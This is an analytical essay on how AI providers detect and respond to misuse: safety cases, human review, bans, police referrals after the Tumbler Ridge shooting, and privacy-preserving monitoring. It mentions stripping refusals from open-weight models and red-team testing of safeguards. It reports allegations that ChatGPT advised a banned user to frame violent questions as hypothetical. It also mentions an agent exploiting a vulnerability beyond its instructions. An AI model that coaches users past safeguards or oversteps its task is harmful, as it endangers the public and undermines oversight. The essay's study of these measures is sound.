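Anyone can download an open-weight model. If an offender runs one on their own computer, no provider receives the prompts, so neither trigger-based nor continuous monitoring detects the misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report explains that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any accompanying monitor, and that the developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could still monitor its use there.

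A model's built-in safeguards may be weak even before anyone removes them. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro against requests about weapons of mass destruction, hacking and terrorism, and called the results "stark".

How much an offender loses by switching from a monitored service to an open-weight model depends on the task. According to the UK AI Security Institute, two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, perform about as well on hacking tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A hacker who needs the newest abilities therefore still loses something by switching, though less than before, while a fraudster who needs fluent translations probably loses very little.

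The institute argues for strong safeguards because it expects them to delay broad access to a dangerous ability, though not to prevent all misuse. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses. On this view, monitoring a leading model can be worthwhile even if every ability it protects eventually becomes available elsewhere, but the benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

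### Arguing that safeguards are good enough

If no safeguard stops everything, a provider needs a way to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One way is to make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to give dangerous help. Once tests show that the model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, in which it argues that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

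*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. The case concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer must show that the model, with its safeguards, keeps expected large-scale harm below a set limit.

The developer first pays a team of testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each tester gets for a given amount of effort. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by measuring how hard it is to get a new account past the identity checks.

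The developer then estimates how many novices would try to cause harm, how long they would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of time. The model saves them time, but the safeguards slow them down. The developer can combine these estimates to compare the risk with and without the model.

Bans can matter a lot in this calculation, even if the monitor misses most individual requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 100 answers and each new account takes eight hours of work to get. If the monitor bans the user after every tenth answer, the user needs nine replacement accounts, which adds 72 hours. If the ban comes after every 50 answers instead, the user needs only one replacement, which adds eight hours. A provider could therefore improve its safety case by detecting misuse sooner as well as by detecting more of it.

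The safeguards in the example are close to trigger-based monitoring. Classifiers block harmful requests and log the incidents, and repeated incidents lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban. Clymer and colleagues do not rely on a full log of innocent traffic. But they assume that the test requests represent what a real offender would ask, so their argument is weaker for projects made up of harmless-looking pieces. The penalty for a ban also depends on the provider being able to ban the offender individually, which is often impossible when thousands of people share a business customer's API account.

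Several of the most important inputs are expert judgments, including how long novices would persist. The developer must also keep testing after launch and fix new weaknesses before the risk passes the limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary.

GovAI's proposed standard would make such arguments easier to compare. Developers would report safeguards separately for each major way of accessing a model, since protection can differ between platforms. For example, a safety case based on the 30-day logs of OpenAI's own API would not automatically apply to the same model on Bedrock, where AWS keeps only flagged traffic.

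### Deterrence and delay

Supporters can reply that recall understates the value of monitoring because it doesn't measure the misuse that monitoring prevents. Some people may never attempt misuse because they expect the provider to notice. Others may give up after a warning, or spend so much time replacing accounts that they accomplish less.

There is fairly good evidence that safeguards can delay attackers. The UK AI Security Institute found that stronger safeguards increased the time an expert needed from 10 minutes to over seven hours, although this result concerns blocking more than monitoring. Brown and colleagues' monitor also caught artificial campaigns earlier than the standard monitor did, which would give an attacker less time before a ban.

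The evidence that monitoring deters misuse is much weaker. Clymer and colleagues modelled deterrence using estimates of how much effort offenders would tolerate, but they did not observe any offenders giving up. In the distillation campaign, the operators moved to another pool of accounts after Anthropic banned one, so the ban hindered them without stopping them. The workers in the Cambodian romance scam who gave their occupation as "scammer" evidently did not expect ChatGPT's operator to act on it. However, caught offenders are poor evidence either way, because anyone deterred by monitoring would not appear in the reports.

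In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. A provider could test whether such measures deter misuse by showing different warnings to randomly chosen groups of users after a blocked request, then comparing how often each group tried again. However, it could not easily tell whether users who stopped had given up or moved to another model.

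## What happens after a flag: human review, bans and police referrals

A warning is the mildest response to a flag. A provider can also close the account or report the user to the police, and these decisions depend on people as well as classifiers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's systems flagged a user eight months before she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Staff read her conversations and the company closed her account, but it did not report her to the police.

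### What the reviewer sees

Some flags are much stronger evidence than others, so a provider has to sort them before anyone reads the text. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. A hash match is close to proof that the file is one of those images, but text that scores high for violent language may have been written by a novelist, someone frightened by the news or someone planning an attack.

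The reviewer's main advantage over the classifier is context. A question about the exits of a shopping centre could be research for a thriller, but it looks more worrying if the same user spent the previous week writing about a grudge against the people who work there. Earlier messages can also clear a user, for example by showing that a violent passage is part of a manuscript.

How much context the reviewer gets depends on what the provider stored. ChatGPT keeps conversations until the user deletes them, so a reviewer may be able to look back over months. Under a strictly trigger-based design, the reviewer has only the flagged text and whatever the system captured with it. Continuous storage can therefore lead to better decisions about a flag, even when the stored conversations weren't used to raise it.

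### How much there is to read

The hypothetical provider with 100 million conversations a day had about 5,900 flags a day, roughly six in seven of them false. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, that is about 490 hours of work a day, or 61 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. With the more pessimistic error rate for the second classifier, the provider would need more than 700 reviewers.

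Human reviewers are there to consider context, and they have less time for it when they work faster. A reviewer who has just dismissed six flags may also expect the seventh to be false. OpenAI's statement on community safety does not give the number of reviewers, the time they spend on a case or the share of flags they dismiss.

OpenAI's newest measures automate part of the response to a flag. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes an October 30, 2026 post in which the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens in several chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. An automatic rule can act within seconds, but it could also end a crime writer's harmless conversation without anyone having looked at it. The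 post did not define the warning signs.

### Bans, appeals and wrongful bans

When OpenAI decides to ban a user, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Most bans for violence go no further, and nobody outside the company hears about them.

Users can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the appeals itself. Its statement does not include the number of appeals or how often they succeed. Even those figures would not reliably show how many bans were wrongful, because some innocent users switch to another service instead of appealing, and some guilty users appeal. A provider could get a better estimate by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of banned cases without seeing the original decision. It could do the same with dismissed flags to find out how often its reviewers miss real threats. Both checks require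 the provider to keep the text for some time after the decision.

Banning a business customer can affect many people who did nothing wrong. Google reviews suspicious projects and Microsoft notifies the customer, so both deal mainly with the business rather than the person who typed the prompt. If the business has thousands of users and cannot find the offender, suspending its access cuts off every user.

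A ban also stops the provider from monitoring the user. Someone who opens a new account under different details, or moves to another company's model, looks like any other new user. The provider could instead leave the account open and monitor it, but it would then keep serving someone it suspects of planning violence.

### Self-harm and threats to others

Gizmodo reported in 2025 that OpenAI sends apparent plans to hurt others to human reviewers, who can involve the police. When users mention self-harm or suicide, ChatGPT steers them towards help, and OpenAI normally does not refer them to the police.

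One practical reason for the difference is the number of people involved. Platformer reported that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, expressed suicidal intent. If OpenAI referred one in a thousand of them to the police, it would make about 1,200 referrals a week, compared with an average of about 15 a week over violence in the third quarter of 2026. Another reason is that a person in crisis may need a doctor or a friend far more than a police officer.

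OpenAI therefore relies partly on people close to the user. ChatGPT shows local crisis services and encourages users to contact a professional or someone they trust. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent when its systems and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, but it does not give the parent access to the conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI was preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

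Since July, the company has also notified parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. For these families, it has an option between closing the account without telling anyone else and calling the police.

Some cases involve both self-harm and danger to others. A person planning a murder-suicide may write mostly about their own death. A system that treats the conversation as self-harm would offer a crisis line when a reviewer should be assessing the danger to others.

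### When a provider contacts the police

OpenAI says it refers users to police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Staff assess serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. The criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon and a date but may still be about to attack someone. OpenAI's statement does not list the criteria.

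Anthropic's public rules on disclosure are general ones under which the company normally gives user information to the authorities only when valid legal process requires it, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). It makes an exception when it believes that sharing information immediately may help prevent imminent physical harm or death. The exception allows Anthropic to report a user but does not specify when it will. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic's policies omit who decides, how quickly and against what threshold.

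The rules Google and Microsoft publish for monitoring developers' traffic mostly cover suspicious projects and customers, so they are a poor guide to what either company would do if one person threatened violence.

Referrals bypass the checks that apply when the police ask for data. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the text of conversations, and at least a subpoena for other user data. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when notice could endanger someone. In an emergency that risks death or serious injury, officers can ask without a warrant, but they must explain why there is no time to get one.

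In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests and 62 of 75 ordinary requests for content. When the company makes a referral, its own staff decide whether the danger justifies handing over a user's words, a question that would otherwise usually go to a judge. The policy's promise to notify users covers government demands and does not mention reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

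Retention periods also limit what the police can obtain. They can ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days and then request another 90, but this covers only data that still exists. If investigators identify a suspect six weeks after that person's last API request, OpenAI will probably have deleted the default log.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account. Van Rootselaar was 17 at the time, according to a legal claim covered in Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed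 to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning in June, so the case had not met its threshold for a referral, The Republic reported. OpenAI has acknowledged that Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. The company says it did not know about that account until after the attack (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police when OpenAI first flagged her.

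#### What the lawsuits allege

What happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 remains in dispute. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, alleging that the safety team had found a credible and imminent threat and recommended calling the police, but that Altman and other leaders overruled it. The lawsuit cites the Wall Street Journal article, as Jones and Novak Jones note, so the two are not independent sources for the same claim.

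People who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September. They allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overrode the recommendation because of public relations concerns. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He also denied that political or public relations factors played any part.

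The remedy depends on which account is right. If investigators found an imminent threat and executives overruled them, OpenAI needs to change who has the final decision. If the case fell below the threshold, as OpenAI maintains, it needs to reconsider that threshold.

The government of British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco later that month. It claimed that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). That would be hard to prove, because eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, and the outcome would have depended on what the police found and could legally do. As of late September, no court had tested the allegations against OpenAI. The company had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia.

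The province also says OpenAI refused to give it the conversations, while the RCMP says every company it sent a request to has complied. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI generally requires a warrant or something similar before releasing content, and police can obtain one in a criminal investigation.

Mother Jones, an American magazine, published what it said were extracts from the conversations in September, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the article. According to the magazine, OpenAI closed the original account because the user had asked for advice about mass killings at a famous, real shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT allegedly advised her to avoid real locations and present her questions as fictional or hypothetical. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press' requests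 for comment.

#### What more logging would have added

More logging would probably not have changed the decision in June 2025. The automated systems had flagged the account, and staff had read the conversations. A trigger-based design would have kept the same flagged text. The company had to decide what the text meant and whether it justified calling the police. A larger archive would have helped only if it contained more evidence of her intentions.

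The second account is a better reason to analyse accounts together. After OpenAI banned a user it considered dangerous, it could no longer monitor them, and it had not told anyone who could. If its systems had connected the new account to the old one, reviewers would have known that the supposedly hypothetical questions came from someone OpenAI had already banned. They might then have found the evidence of imminent planning that OpenAI says it lacked in June.

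OpenAI could have looked for the second account without storing more of everyone's text. ChatGPT kept conversations by default, so those on the second account probably existed unless the user had deleted them. The company could also have kept a record of the banned account, such as device details, payment information or embeddings of the flagged chats, and compared new accounts with it. A trigger-based provider can do the same, because the record comes from an account it has already flagged. But OpenAI might have had to keep the record for eight months, much longer than a 30-day window.

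#### What OpenAI changed

The threshold in OpenAI's April statement is nearly the same as the one it gave reporters in February. The visible difference is that the April version can cover users who do not spell out a target, means and timing. OpenAI does not say whether this was new or whether it would have led to a referral in June 2025. The company also says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation.

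The October post went further, announcing that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. The parental notification rule is more relevant to the failure in June. OpenAI would now tell the parents of a 17-year-old it banned for violence, if their accounts were linked.

### The Florida arrest

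A case in Florida raised the opposite concern, that a provider may be too quick to call the police. According to an arrest report described by Tech Times UK, a 30-year-old woman told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she intended to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she allegedly wrote about getting a new gun and called the situation a "last chance". According to the report, Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and human reviewers then reported them to the police.

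Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The authorities charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a diary. These are allegations, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation.

If the arrest report is accurate, the messages named a target, mentioned a weapon and suggested that she might act soon. That is stronger evidence of an imminent attack than OpenAI says it had in June 2025. A reviewer could not have known whether she was writing down private thoughts or announcing a plan, so reporting her looks defensible even if she never meant to hurt anyone. In that case, though, she would be facing a felony charge over messages she may have thought nobody else would read.

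Anthropic had made another referral in August. According to Brinsa, a Claude user claimed on a Friday afternoon to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested him. A spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended, but more than three days is a long time to wait if a threat is imminent. Because the alleged targets were Anthropic's own staff, the case is also weak evidence of how readily the company reports threats against other people.

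### The cost of moving the threshold

A looser rule for police referrals would make another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge less likely, but wrongful referrals more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers examine 20,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year and that 10 of the users will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the provider refers 5 of those 10 and about 100 of the other users (0.5 percent). Under a looser rule, it refers 9 of the 10 and about 1,000 of the others (5 percent).

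The looser rule refers four more future attackers to the police, along with about 900 more people who would never have attacked anyone. Even under the strict rule, about 95 percent of the people referred are harmless. A provider is therefore not necessarily careless if a large share of its referrals come to nothing.

Supporters of a lower threshold for police referrals can argue that a referral only starts an inquiry. The police can often check whether someone owns a gun or has threatened people before, while a provider sees little beyond the chats. But a visit from armed officers can traumatise an innocent person, and many vague reports may delay the response to the few that matter. Whether a lower threshold does more good than harm depends partly on what the police do with a report, which the provider does not control.

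### What the referral count leaves out

OpenAI said in its October 30 post that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post does not specify which countries or agencies received them, how many involved threats to specific people or how many led to arrests or charges. The post also gives no figure for an earlier quarter and no number of users or conversations for comparison.

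The post also leaves out how many cases reviewers considered but decided not to refer. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 referrals reflect a high or low threshold. A change in the number of referrals would be as hard to interpret as a change in the number of bans.

OpenAI's regular transparency figures do not fill the gap, because they count requests that governments send to the company.

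| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, but it has no count of referrals over violence. The number of child-safety reports doesn't equal the number of offenders, because OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content.

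OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and its post links to two news stories as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, Brazilian authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

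These dates put his arrest around June 20, so the referral came before the third quarter and cannot be one of the 200. The alleged plot is also unproven. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or was helping him write a story. OpenAI's own reviewers look at the surrounding conversation for this reason, and the police need it too.

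OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but has not committed to publishing figures for bans or referrals by country.

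## Monitoring without giving the provider's staff the text

Bans and police referrals usually depend on an employee of the provider reading the conversation. Many businesses, such as banks, hospitals and law firms, cannot allow that because they hold text that outsiders may not see. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system in which software compares a customer's requests over time without the provider's staff reading them. Both systems are close to continuous monitoring, because the software needs a stored history to search, but they change who stores that history and who investigates a flag.

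### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19 for business customers, including those with zero data retention (ZDR). In a briefing that Axios covered, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of what PSP should catch. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is ordinary, but together they may point to a cyberattack.

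A ZDR customer that uses PSP keeps its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated system searches this text for patterns across related interactions. When the system finds one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share the relevant text with OpenAI to appeal or explain legitimate activity.

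Bloomberg reported that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. In its developer documentation, OpenAI now treats PSP as an existing option for ZDR customers and refers them to a setup guide and the white paper, but gives no launch date. Customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements before they can use PSP.

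#### Encrypted logs that OpenAI stores

In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI said its staff would have no copy of the keys.

Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", keeps encrypted logs that staff cannot read unless the law requires it. The documentation now describes it as a form of PSP. OpenAI can move a customer to it by giving written notice that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR. Unlike with Safety Retention, the documentation does not limit this to cases of severe risk.

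It also does not specify who holds the keys. If only the customer held them, OpenAI could not carry out a legally required review without the customer's help. The exception for legal duties therefore leaves it unclear whether OpenAI cannot read these logs or has only promised not to.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, less than three months after its 30-day rule took effect. With EFS, a customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

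Large banks helped to shape the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an American group that includes the security chiefs of major banks, spent months working on it with Anthropic. They worked out who should hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

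Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the system alerts a customer by creating a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its cloud storage or through an API and feed into the software it already uses to track security alerts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so investigators have to look these up in their own storage. The system can also flag an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to get into an internal database, which a company would want to know about even if none of its staff had done anything wrong.

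Anthropic's announcement presented customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so knowing that a company uses EFS is not enough to tell where its text is stored.

#### How far the rollout had got

Kovacs reported that EFS was in public beta by November 24. The beta covered Anthropic's developer platform, the AWS version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft's cloud was planned. Anthropic had also promised EFS for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, but neither appears in Pogorelec's list of supported platforms. Eligible organisations were to receive setup instructions, so EFS was in use by early December but not open to every business.

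AWS's temporary zero data retention (ZDR) exemption for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 ends on December 31, 2026, so some Bedrock customers had little time left to switch.

On Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. This gives the customer one fewer company to trust, but it may hide connections between misuse on different platforms. If an offender uses Claude through Bedrock one day and through Google Cloud the next, neither system has data on all of the activity unless the companies share signals.

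Storing each customer's text separately also makes it harder to connect accounts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested grouped similar requests from all users, so it could connect accounts that had nothing else in common. To do this with customer-held storage, a provider would need some shared record, such as embeddings of suspicious requests from many customers. Both companies want to catch offenders who coordinate across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software compares one customer's text with another's.

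The table compares the arrangements, assuming that an EFS customer has turned on all three options.

| | PSP with ZDR | PSP with storage at OpenAI | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | No separate rule; the customer controls the storage | The customer in the August plan; not specified for Private Retention | The customer |
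| What the software analyses | Related interactions | Related interactions | A rolling window, across sessions and accounts |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity of an alert | Category and severity of an alert | Not specified |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| How to appeal | The customer shares text with OpenAI | The customer shares text with OpenAI | No procedure announced |

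### What the underlying tools can guarantee

A provider can keep its staff from reading customers' text with a rule, or with technology that makes the rule hard to break. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. The measures announced in August and September rely on customer-controlled storage and keys. Neither announcement mentions confidential computing, attestation or differential privacy.

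#### Customer-managed keys

A cloud service typically encrypts each stored file with a separate data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key that the customer controls. To open the file, a program must send a request to a key service to decrypt the data key. The customer can see a record of these requests and refuse them. A thief who copies the disk gets only unreadable data, and the customer can later cut off the provider's access.

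Encrypting text with a customer's own keys protects it in storage, and OpenAI offers this for content stored "at-rest", according to *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*. But the model needs readable text to produce an answer, and the monitoring software needs it to find patterns. In *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, DeepLearning.AI, an education company, distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the text from a promise that the company's systems cannot. Without further protection, someone who can change the monitoring software could make it save a copy of the text somewhere else.

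#### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip. The chip isolates the software's memory from the operating system and the machine's administrators.

Remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running there. The chip computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer's key service compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match.

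A monitoring system built this way would keep the text encrypted in storage. The monitoring program would start in the protected area, prove its identity, receive the key, analyse the text and send out only a category and a severity. An administrator could not read the program's memory. Replacing the program with a version that copied prompts would also fail, because the altered version would have a different fingerprint and would not get the key.

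The hardware for this is already on sale. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype that runs language models on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics chips, with attestation for both kinds of chip and a tamper-proof log of the software. The prototype is designed to answer requests privately, but the same protections could cover a program that searches stored text.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone still has to inspect the code and what it sends out. This is particularly awkward for misuse monitoring because a provider doesn't want offenders to study its detection rules and must update them often. Every update to the attested software changes its fingerprint. An independent auditor could inspect each version in confidence and approve it, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. Tetali lists software updates as an open challenge,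 along with trust boundaries, appeals and incidents.

Confidential computing also depends on the chip having no exploitable flaws. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

Restricting alerts to a small set of fixed messages limits how much text a faulty or malicious monitoring program can leak. If each alert has one of 50 categories and one of four severities, there are 200 possible messages, so an alert carries less than 8 bits of information, about as much as one typed character. The program would need to send thousands of alerts to leak a page of text, and a customer would probably notice them. An alert can still be sensitive, since it may reveal that a bank has a possible security problem.

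#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics, which puts a mathematical limit on how much they can reveal about any individual. Clio's privacy filters add no such noise, and CLIOPATRA showed that summaries like Clio's can still leak private information.

A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set of results S,

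Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

Suppose a provider counts how many accounts asked about each topic, with each account counted once. It can achieve ε = 1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 accounts to each count. An outsider who sees the noisy counts can raise their estimate of the odds that a particular account asked about a particular topic by a factor of at most 2.7. If they put the odds at 1 to 100,000 before, their new estimate is still below 3 to 100,000.

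Misuse monitoring has to single out an account, but differential privacy is designed to prevent that, so it protects an offender as well as everyone else. A noisy count could easily reveal a group as large as the network of 3,500 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, but it would not identify the accounts.

Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If the provider reports a new count every day at ε = 1, the combined ε after 30 days is 30, and the limit on what an outsider can learn rises to a factor of about 10 trillion, which offers no protection. To keep the total at 1 for the month, the provider has to add about 30 times as much noise to each count. The standard deviation is then about 42 accounts, which makes a ring of 50 hard to detect.

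Differential privacy is more useful for checking a monitoring system than for catching offenders. For example, customers could report noisy counts of the alerts they dismissed in each category. The provider would learn from a high count that a classifier needed work, but not whose alerts had been false.

### Is this zero retention?

OpenAI's definition of ZDR covers only what OpenAI keeps, so a customer can store a log for PSP and still have ZDR. Anthropic makes a similar claim for EFS. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text has moved to the customer's storage. This implies that a copy exists briefly before the transfer.

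The log nevertheless exists, and the provider's software can search it. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says more generally in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over that period.

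Ordinary ZDR did not require the customer to keep anything, so a law firm could use a model without creating a lasting record of the conversation on either side. Under PSP or EFS, the firm has to store a record that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. DeepLearning.AI's comparison noted that neither company had explained whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from the customer's servers. It also noted that neither had published an independent audit, though it was written before OpenAI's white paper was due.

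Customer-held storage would be more accurately called "zero retention by the provider". It still offers protection, because a breach of the provider's systems would not expose months of text from every customer at once. It offers less protection to a bank's clients or a hospital's patients, whose information remains in a log that might not otherwise exist. When OpenAI stores the text itself, even "zero retention by the provider" would be false, and OpenAI's documentation uses a different name, Private Retention.

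It is also unclear how long EFS customers must keep their logs. DeepLearning.AI expected the 30-day period to carry over, while The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies. If a customer could keep logs for only three days, Anthropic's software would miss most of a slow campaign, just as monitoring at the provider would with a short retention period.

### When the customer is the offender

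Both designs work best when the customer is a victim. If a thief steals a bank's API key, or an employee misuses the model, the bank has good reason to investigate. It can also do so better than the provider, because it can match a request to a particular employee or computer, while the provider may see only one account used by thousands of people.

A front company set up by criminals has the opposite incentive. An alert would warn it that the software had flagged its activity, and might help it avoid the next alert. The front company could also delete or alter the stored text, or withdraw the decryption key. With PSP, OpenAI would at least receive the category and severity and could close the account. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether Anthropic also receives the flags that EFS sends to customers.

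A provider could detect tampering without keeping the text. It could save a hash of each prompt and answer as it handles them, then have the monitoring software check that the customer's log contains a matching entry for each hash. A missing or altered entry would itself be a reason to raise a flag. The announcements do not describe such a check.

The companies limit the danger mainly by choosing who can join, and their real-time classifiers still check each request. This seems adequate for the first customers, since a large bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. The protection would be weaker if any business with a credit card could use the designs.

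Companies that build products on Claude or ChatGPT fall somewhere in between. An honest company may still have some dishonest users. It often knows those users better than the provider does, but may be reluctant to lose a paying client over an alert.

### Flags that the provider cannot check

A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can tell if an apparent attack was a security exercise. With PSP, OpenAI has to decide using only the alert's category and severity. In the earlier example of a two-stage classifier, about six in seven flags were false. If PSP's alerts were no more precise, closing an account after each one would mostly punish innocent customers and cut off everyone at the customer's company. Waiting for the customer to explain would be fairer, but it would give a real attacker more time.

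OpenAI's answer is to let customers share text when they appeal. That solves the problem for a software company whose flagged prompts contain nothing secret. But a law firm may not be free to hand over a client's confidential material, even to get its access back. A dishonest customer could also share only the harmless parts of a conversation, or invent a harmless one. Saved hashes would help with this too, because OpenAI could confirm that the text it received matched the original.

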